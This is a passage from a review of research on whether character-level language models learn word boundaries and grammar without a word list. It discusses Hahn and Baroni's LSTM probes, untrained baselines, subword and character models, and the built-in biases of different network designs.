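| Simple RNN, best unit | 65.6 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| Simple RNN, full hidden state | 90.5 | 85.0 | 91.5 |
| **Balanced, new words (accuracy, %)** | | | |
| LSTM, best unit | 77.5 | 80.8 | 75.5 |
| LSTM, full hidden state | 90.0 | 79.7 | 82.9 |
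| Simple RNN, best unit | 65.9 | 67.0 | 71.4 |
| Simple RNN, full hidden state | 76.8 | 75.8 | 75.9 |

The F1 scores here are for boundaries, so they are not comparable with the 63, 55 and 60 from the draft. They are still high, since a probe that classified every letter as the end of a word would score about 35 if words average 4.7 letters.

In ordinary text, a probe using one LSTM unit detected word boundaries nearly as well as a probe using the full hidden state. On new words, the gap was larger in English and Italian, so much of the information must be in other units. In German, the single-unit probe did slightly better, even though the full state includes that unit. The full probe probably overfitted, because it had many more weights to fit to 1,000 examples.

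### Errors in German

Hahn and Baroni examined the German unit's most frequent errors on the balanced test. Of the 30 most common failures to split, 24 were frequent sequences of mostly grammatical words, such as *bis zu* ("up to") and *je nach* ("depending on"). Three were city names like Los Angeles. In the other three, the unit missed the boundary between *Bau* ("building") and *von*, *der* or *des*, which introduce the thing being built.

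In the opposite kind of error, the unit indicated a boundary inside a word. Hahn and Baroni left out strings of one or two letters, which are hard to interpret. Many of the most common remaining cases were meaningful parts of words, such as *haupt* in *Hauptstadt* ("capital"), *auf*, which is both a prefix and a preposition, and the suffix *-lich*. Others were accidents of spelling, such as *sie* ("she") at the start of *sieben* ("seven"). Only *rie*, *run* and *ter* had no clear explanation.

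Hahn and Baroni conclude that the unit tracks linguistically important boundaries of several sizes, which fits their doubts about the word as a basic unit. A simpler description would be that its activation rises whenever a familiar string has just ended. This would explain *haupt* and *sie* equally well, and it is close to how Kementchedjhieva and Lopez interpreted the unit in their own model. They trained a second network to find boundaries inside words from their model's hidden state. It scored an F1 of 68.9 where the first part could be a word by itself, as in "drink+ing", and 27.6 where it could not, as in "dis+like".

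### The untrained baseline

Hahn and Baroni took 50% as the chance level for the balanced test because half of the positions were word ends. Goriely and Buttery showed that this baseline can be too low. They used the same kind of probe on small transformers trained on phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, instead of letters. The training data were transcripts of speech around children in 31 languages, with markers between utterances but not between words. They also ran the probe on untrained networks.

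The trained models did better than the untrained ones in all 31 languages, which strongly supports Hahn and Baroni's main finding. They also needed surprisingly little text. Accuracy rose when Goriely and Buttery increased the training text from about 20,000 to about 180,000 words, but hardly rose after that. Hahn and Baroni trained their English models on about 13,000 times as much text. However, only 17 languages had enough text for the 180,000-word models, and only English had enough for the largest model, which was trained on about five million words.

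The untrained networks scored between 51% in French and 68% in Italian. The test has equal numbers of word ends and other positions, but some sounds can still be more common in one than in the other. Four vowels end 84% of the Italian words in the data. Even an untrained network's hidden state depends on the sound it has just received, so the probe can learn that these vowels often end words. If they also filled 40% of the other positions (an invented figure), a probe that classified all four vowels as word ends would be right in 84% of the word-final cases and 60% of the others, or 72% overall.

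To check this explanation, Goriely and Buttery calculated how evenly the final sounds are distributed in each language. On their scale, 0 means every word ends in the same sound and 1 means all sounds are equally common at the ends of words. Italian had the lowest value, 0.51, and French the highest, 0.84. The untrained network tended to score higher on languages with lower values (a correlation of −0.69).

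The choice of baseline could make a large difference to Hahn and Baroni's Italian results. The LSTM's full hidden state is 32.9 points above the 50% chance level, and its boundary unit is 25.5 points above it. These margins would be 14.9 and 7.5 points with a 68% baseline.

But these smaller margins are only an illustration, because the 68% comes from sounds, not letters. Many written French words end in a silent *e*, *s* or *t*, for example, so the French baseline for letters might be well above 51%. An untrained LSTM also combines the current letter with earlier ones differently from an untrained transformer, which could make the last letter easier or harder to recover. A threshold on a single unit can make less use of such cues than a probe on the full hidden state, so its baseline is probably lower. The correct baseline would come from running the 2019 probes on untrained LSTMs and simple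 RNNs, but Hahn and Baroni did not report doing this.

Some of the 2019 evidence does not depend much on this baseline. The simple RNN received the same letters as the LSTM, but its full hidden state scored 13 points lower in English and 7 points lower in Italian, so the last letter alone is unlikely to explain the LSTM's results. The classifier in the 2018 draft did not receive the letters, and Hahn and Baroni compared it with an 8-gram model, a more demanding baseline than chance.

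A recent study of speech also shows why untrained networks are a useful check. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory*, examined HuBERT, a model that learns from audio without word labels. They found two dimensions of its internal state in which the state moves roughly once around a circle during each word. Marking a boundary at the end of each circle gave a boundary F1 of 66.0. The untrained version of HuBERT scored only 16.5, although its path also looked somewhat circular when averaged over many words. The trained model contains information about word boundaries, but this method needs marked boundaries to find the two dimensions.

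### What the unit might be for

Hahn and Baroni think the networks have a unit for boundaries because boundaries are important for prediction. Their correlational evidence shows that the unit's activation rises at the ends of words, but not that the rest of the network uses the unit. One could test this by holding the unit at a constant value and checking whether the model's predictions get worse, especially at the start of the next word, but the paper does not include such a test.

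*A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) uses this approach. The researchers trained a network to repeat words, then switched off its units one at a time. They did the same with ten more networks that differed only in their random starting values. In every network, only two to four units had a large effect on performance. Hahn and Baroni analysed one LSTM per language, so it is also unclear whether another training run would produce a similar boundary unit.

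The unit may also help the network predict punctuation, which was left in the training text. To predict commas and full stops well, a network needs to track where a word could end. This is a weaker version of the problem with spaces, and Hahn and Baroni do not test for it.

Goriely and Buttery's results make this explanation plausible. Besides using the probe, they tried to find word boundaries from the models' predictions alone. For the smallest models, the best cue in 17 of the 31 languages was the probability of the utterance ending, rather than any measure of prediction error. The larger models also favoured this cue, which Christiansen, Allen and Seidenberg had used with a simple recurrent network in 1998. If the boundary units work like this, they would still be tracking words, but with help from the places where the text does mark a boundary.

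### Does a stored vocabulary help?

The LSTM in the 2018 draft recovered the vocabulary poorly, which raises the question of whether a model would segment text better if it could store whole words. Kawakami and colleagues built a model that can. For a string like "anapple", it adds up the probabilities of every possible division, such as "an apple" and "a nap ple". It can produce each segment letter by letter or copy it whole from a lexicon of letter strings that occur often in the training text. The model has to learn which of these strings are useful, and a penalty on long segments keeps it from just copying long stretches of text.

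On a phonemic version of the Brent corpus, the full model found 77.5% of the words. Without the lexicon, it found 43.4%. With the lexicon but no length penalty, it found 36.8%, about the same as with neither (34.9%). So a stored vocabulary can greatly improve segmentation, but only if something also limits what the model treats as a word.

Kawakami and colleagues also tested Elman's method, placing boundaries where an ordinary LSTM's surprisal peaked. This gave an F1 of 41.7 on the version of the corpus in normal spelling, while their own model scored 73.5; neither was trained on marked boundaries. Hahn and Baroni's classifier scored 76.0 on the Brent corpus, but it was trained on marked examples and the data was divided differently, so the comparison is loose. It suggests that an LSTM's predictions contain much of the information needed to find word boundaries, but that extracting it without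 labelled examples is hard. The lexicon also improved prediction slightly, from 2.03 to 1.94 bits per character.

Finding boundaries is also different from knowing which words exist. Ku and Pierrehumbert (2026), in *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling*, trained models on English phonemes without word boundaries and tested whether they gave real words a higher probability than invented ones. When the invented word had the more typical sequence of sounds, every model scored near or below chance. The models seem to have learned more about what English words usually sound like than about which ones are real. Hahn and Baroni's LSTMs might have done better, since their English training text was more than 20 times the size of Ku and Pierrehumbert's largest.

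## Does language learning need a word list?

### Hahn and Baroni's argument

Without a word list or spaces, the character models still handled word classes, agreement, case and some word meaning, all of which linguists usually explain in terms of words. Hahn and Baroni conclude that a learner can pick these up without a word list. Since the word model did better on most of the tests, they describe built-in knowledge of words as "helpful but not strictly required".

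This conclusion concerns only what a learner must start with. The networks may have built up something like a vocabulary during training. Even if an LSTM can learn these patterns from enough text without a list, children may learn them differently. Earlier in the paper, Hahn and Baroni suggest that such knowledge is "not crucial to language learning and processing". This claim goes further than their experiments, which compared networks with each other and not with people.

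Hahn and Baroni also suggest that the brain may store words as a character model does, without a separate entry for each one. A word model has a row of numbers for each word, so one could remove "cat" by deleting its row. Most theories of grammar similarly assume a mental dictionary, sometimes with extra entries for smaller or larger units. A character model has rows only for characters, so whatever it learns about "cat" must be in its recurrent weights, which it also uses to process every other word. Hahn and Baroni left their idea about the brain for future work. Storing words this way might make them harder to find, since Kawakami and colleagues' model found words much better when it had a separate store for them.

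Hahn and Baroni also propose that wordhood is a matter of degree, a "soft" property that emerges from learning, because the boundary unit tracked pieces of text both smaller and larger than words. This evidence is fairly weak. A unit's activation varies continuously, so wordhood would look like a matter of degree even in a language whose words all had sharp boundaries.

Hahn and Baroni call their results preliminary. Their tests were relatively simple, and they trained the networks on encyclopedia text, which is very different from what children hear. They argue that using this text may have made the task harder, because speech to young children is simpler. But they also used an enormous amount of text, and they ask whether built-in word knowledge would matter more if the networks had less text to learn from.

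The choice of languages also limits the study. English, German and Italian have fairly clear written words, and Hahn and Baroni considered such languages a better starting point than ones like Chukchi, where it is unclear what counts as a word. But the case against a fixed word list is strongest in languages like Chukchi, so the study leaves out the languages that would test it best.

### Do spaces help, or do words?

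Nguyen, de Seyssel and colleagues (2022), in *Are word boundaries useful for unsupervised language learning?*, separated the effect of spaces from that of using whole words as input, which Hahn and Baroni had not done. They trained LSTMs on transcripts of English audiobooks, using Hahn and Baroni's design for the character models. The transcripts contain 9 million words, less than half a percent of what the 2019 English models were trained on. The transcripts have no punctuation, so the networks could not use commas to find the ends of words, but they did receive a marker at the start and end of each sentence.

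Each model was scored on three tests. The first checked whether the model gave a real word like "brick" a higher probability than an invented one like "blick". The second checked whether it gave a grammatical sentence, such as "The forgotten newspaper article was bad", a higher probability than the same sentence with "forgot" in place of "forgotten". The third compared the similarity of the model's internal representations of two words with human ratings of how similar the words are. People rated "abduct" and "kidnap" 8.63 out of 10, and "abduct" and "tap" 0.5. The score on this third test is the correlation between the model's similarities and the human ones, multiplied by 100.

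| | Real or invented word (%, chance 50) | Grammar (%, chance 50) | Word similarity (chance 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, spaces kept | 93.8 | 63.02 | 2.68 |
| Characters, no spaces | 93.67 | 60.62 | 2.52 |
| Whole words | 24.76 | 66.68 | 32.96 |
| Whole words, rare ones spelled out | 90.83 | 65.78 | 20.61 |
| Characters, automatic boundaries | 84.77 | 55.88 | 1.59 |
| Automatic chunks, rare ones spelled out | 91.28 | 63.02 | 16.18 |

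Removing the spaces hardly affected word recognition. The word-level model's score of 24.76 on that test is uninformative because the model replaces every invented word with the unknown-word symbol, which is often more probable than a real word. In grammar, the word-level model is 6.06 points ahead of the character model without spaces. The spaces account for 2.40 of these points, and using words rather than characters as units accounts for the other 3.66.

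The similarity scores show a different pattern. Removing the spaces lowered the character model's score by only 0.16 points, while the character model with spaces already scored about 30 points below the word model. So nearly all of the difference comes from using characters as units. Nguyen and colleagues attribute a 28% drop on this test to missing boundaries, but that figure matches a comparison between the word model and their best model without boundaries, which takes phonemes as input. It therefore includes the effect of smaller units as well as the effect of removing spaces. One could still defend the figure because a learner who cannot find boundaries cannot have whole words either.

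Nguyen and colleagues' similarity test measures something different from Hahn and Baroni's sentence-completion test. A score of 2.52 for similarity can therefore be consistent with the character LSTM coming within about four points of the word model in sentence completion. To complete sentences, the model only has to make the right sentence more probable, and it can use what it has learned in any form. For the similarity test, Nguyen and colleagues gave the model single words, combined its hidden states over all the characters of a word into one list of numbers, and measured how close two such lists were. A character model's hidden state has to help predict the next letter, so words with similar spellings may end up close together even if their meanings differ.

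The scores also depend heavily on which layer is used and how the states are combined. With RoBERTa, a large transformer, Nguyen and colleagues got development scores from about 5 to 32 by varying these choices. A low score therefore shows that word meaning is not easy to extract from a character model this way, but it doesn't show that the model lacks it. Nguyen and colleagues' models also had less than a quarter as much training text as Hahn and Baroni's models trained on novels.

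Nguyen and colleagues ran a segmentation algorithm on the text without spaces to see whether a learner could find useful units by itself. Fewer than half of the words it proposed were correct. When they only marked the algorithm's word boundaries in the character model's text, the model did worse on all three tests than with no boundaries. But even a rather inaccurate list of chunks can apparently be useful. When they used the chunks as units and spelled out the rarer ones letter by letter, the grammar score rose from 60.62 to 63.02 and the similarity score from 2.52 to 16.18.

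These results support the "helpful" part of Hahn and Baroni's conclusion, but they also suggest that a learner could make its own word list. The segmentation algorithm does assume that text consists of recurring items from a vocabulary, so it is built to look for words, but it isn't given any particular words in advance.

The smaller differences are less reliable. Nguyen and colleagues give no error margins, and when they removed the boundaries from the phoneme model, its similarity score rose from 2.80 to 7.24. They also trained their models on only one amount of text, so the experiment does not show whether boundaries matter more when text is scarce.

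### Characters and subwords

Most large language models now use subwords, common strings of letters that may be whole words or parts of words. A standard method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair. This gives a model larger units while still allowing it to process rare words.

Character models are better than subword models at learning which words exist. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2025), in *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*, trained small transformers of both kinds on 10 million words from a collection meant to resemble the language children encounter. They took 1,000 common and 1,000 rare words, made up a matching non-word for each, such as "monding" for "sending", and checked whether the models gave the real word a higher probability. The character models did so for 98% to 99% of the common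 words and 83% to 93% of the rare ones, compared with 71% to 84% and 58% to 69% for the subword models.

The gap was smaller when the words appeared in suitable sentences, where the subword models reached 87% to 93% on common words. Bunzeck and Zarrieß conclude that these models rely on context to recognise words. The character models also learned words before grammar, whereas the subword models improved on both at the same time. Bunzeck and Zarrieß consider the character models' order more like that of children.

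However, the test without context may be somewhat unfair to subword models. One subword model trained on 100 million words scored 35.6% on common words and 79.1% on rare ones. It is unlikely to have learned the rare words better, so the score probably also depends on how such a model processes a word with only a space before it.

Subword models remained slightly better at grammar. With 10 million words of training text, the largest subword model scored 64.6% on a broad grammar test and the largest character model scored 62.1%. With 100 million words, a subword model scored 77.8% and a comparable character model scored 77.4%. This suggests that the disadvantage of characters may shrink with more text, although the second pair of models also differed in design from the first. All of these models had spaces in their training text, and the test put a space before each word, so the study supports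 using characters as units but doesn't show that models can learn without marked word boundaries.

Recent work on larger models has mixed results. These models often read text as bytes, the numbers computers use to store it, and in English one byte is usually one character. According to *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026), byte and character models beat subword models on tasks that involve manipulating letters and perform about as well on popular general benchmarks. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) describes byte models as consistently behind in both training efficiency and performance on later tasks. One of its hypotheses is that subword boundaries help because they tend to match units of meaning, which would be close to what Hahn and Baroni mean by helpful word knowledge. However, neither letter manipulation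 tasks nor general benchmarks test grammar the way Hahn and Baroni's study did.

### Are the networks blank slates?

Even without a word list, a network's design may favour some patterns over others. In the 2022 book chapter *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing*, Baroni argues that modern networks are not blank slates. He says they have a great deal of structure before they see any text, and that different designs can draw very different conclusions from the same data. He raises this as an objection to a common argument among researchers, that if a network learns some part of grammar from text alone, people may not need inborn knowledge of it.

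His main example comes from Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*. In Baroni's simplified version, a network learns from only four examples:

aabaa → b

bbabb → a

aaaaa → a

bbbbb → b

The answer could be the middle letter or the third letter, since these are the same in a string of five. The two rules give different answers for a longer string like "aaabaaa", where the middle letter is "b" and the third is "a". The training data fits both rules equally well, so a network that consistently follows one of them must do so because of its design or the way it was trained. Baroni compares the middle-letter rule to grammar rules that depend on sentence structure, and the third-letter rule to ones that just count positions.

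In the actual experiment, the training strings had nine letters, so the second rule picked the fifth letter. Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained each type of network 100 times from different random starting points and tested it on strings of 5 to 13 letters. They counted how often a network followed one rule without exception:

| Type of network | Always the middle letter (%) | Always the fifth letter (%) |
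|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0 | 100 |
| Transformer | 69 | 0 |
| LSTM with attention | 30 | 0 |
| LSTM without attention | 5 | 0 |

A convolutional network combines neighbouring symbols within a small window. Attention lets a network look back directly at any earlier part of its input.

Most of the LSTMs followed neither rule perfectly, so Kharitonov and Chaabouni also measured how easily each network learned further examples of each rule. They added up the negative log-probabilities of the correct answers while retraining the network on more and more examples, so a lower total means the network learned the rule more easily. The LSTM without attention weakly preferred the middle-letter rule, with a total of 31 against 62 for the position rule. Baroni's chapter wrongly groups this LSTM with the convolutional network as strongly preferring the position rule. His general point still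 holds, because the convolutional network and the transformer generalise in opposite ways.

The preference also depends on dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The LSTMs lost the preference when Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained them without dropout. Hahn and Baroni used almost no dropout in their character LSTMs, which also had no attention. So this experiment gives little reason to think those LSTMs strongly preferred hierarchical structure, though it can't rule that out because the tasks are so different.

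The chapter does not mention the 2019 study, but the two are in some tension. Hahn and Baroni described their set-up as "almost as tabula rasa as it gets", yet their own results show that a network's design matters. The simple RNN read the same text as the LSTM but did much worse on most of the grammatical tests. The LSTM's gates amount to a built-in assumption that information from much earlier in the text may still be useful. This comparison is weaker evidence than the four-example experiment, partly because the simple RNNs may have needed more training. Also, a short memory limits what a network can learn, rather than making it prefer one of two rules it could learn equally well.

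Hahn and Baroni don't claim that their models start as a completely blank slate. The title says "nearly", and they attribute the results to a large corpus together with the "weak priors" of an LSTM. None of these priors includes a list of words, so the conclusion about word lists still holds. But the study doesn't show that a learner with no relevant priors at all could learn a language.

Whether the priors are weak or strong may also depend on the amount of data. A network's preferences determine nearly all of how it generalises from four examples, but 2.3 billion words of text rule out many wrong generalisations by themselves. Kharitonov and Chaabouni likewise expect built-in preferences to matter more when data is scarce. Children hear far less language than these networks were trained on, so the networks' success is weaker evidence about the preferences a child would need.

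### Networks as theories

Baroni proposes treating networks as theories of language. He sees a design such as the LSTM as a general theory that defines a range of possible grammars. Training it on German text produces one of them, a system that predicts which German sentences are acceptable. This approach is difficult, he thinks, because researchers seldom know how a trained network produces its behaviour and rarely have a linguistic reason for choosing a design. At one workshop on analysing language networks, for example, 12 of the 13 relevant papers in 2018 studied LSTMs. Two years later, all nine studied transformers, because these had become standard in engineering.

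As an example of a better approach, Baroni describes work he did with Yair Lakretz and others. They found that word-based LSTMs use a few units to carry a noun's number to its verb, and that these units can hold only one number at a time. They therefore predicted that in sentences like "The kid that the dogs near the toy like is tired", agreement between "dogs" and "like" would be harder than agreement between "kid" and "is", although the second pair is further apart. The prediction held for LSTMs and, more weakly, for people.

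Some linguists who believe in inborn grammar are open to this approach. Cristiano Chesi, who works in Noam Chomsky's tradition, calls Baroni's argument "entirely reasonable" in *A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling* (2025). He compares a network's design to what Chomsky called the language acquisition device, the inborn mechanism that lets a child learn a grammar, and a trained network to an adult's knowledge of a language. Chesi reports that nearly all the linguists who replied to him in the same journal issue objected that imitating language does not explain it. Several added that nobody can understand the networks' inner workings well enough to call the networks theories.

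Another objection is that neural networks can in principle approximate any function, so they rule nothing out. Chesi answers that the same is true of grammars with unrestricted rules, and that linguists have dealt with this by looking for the right restrictions. He and his colleagues tried something similar with a recurrent network, changing its gates so that it combined words more as linguistic theory suggests. The network barely reached the baseline on a standard grammar test, but its choices within each type of sentence became more consistent, whether right or wrong.

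Chesi also requires a theory of language learning to reach adult-like performance from a reasonable amount of the language children hear. Hahn and Baroni's LSTMs do not meet this standard. A fairer test of whether children need a word list would be to train character models on transcripts of speech to children and compare them with models that differ only in having a list or a tendency to build one.
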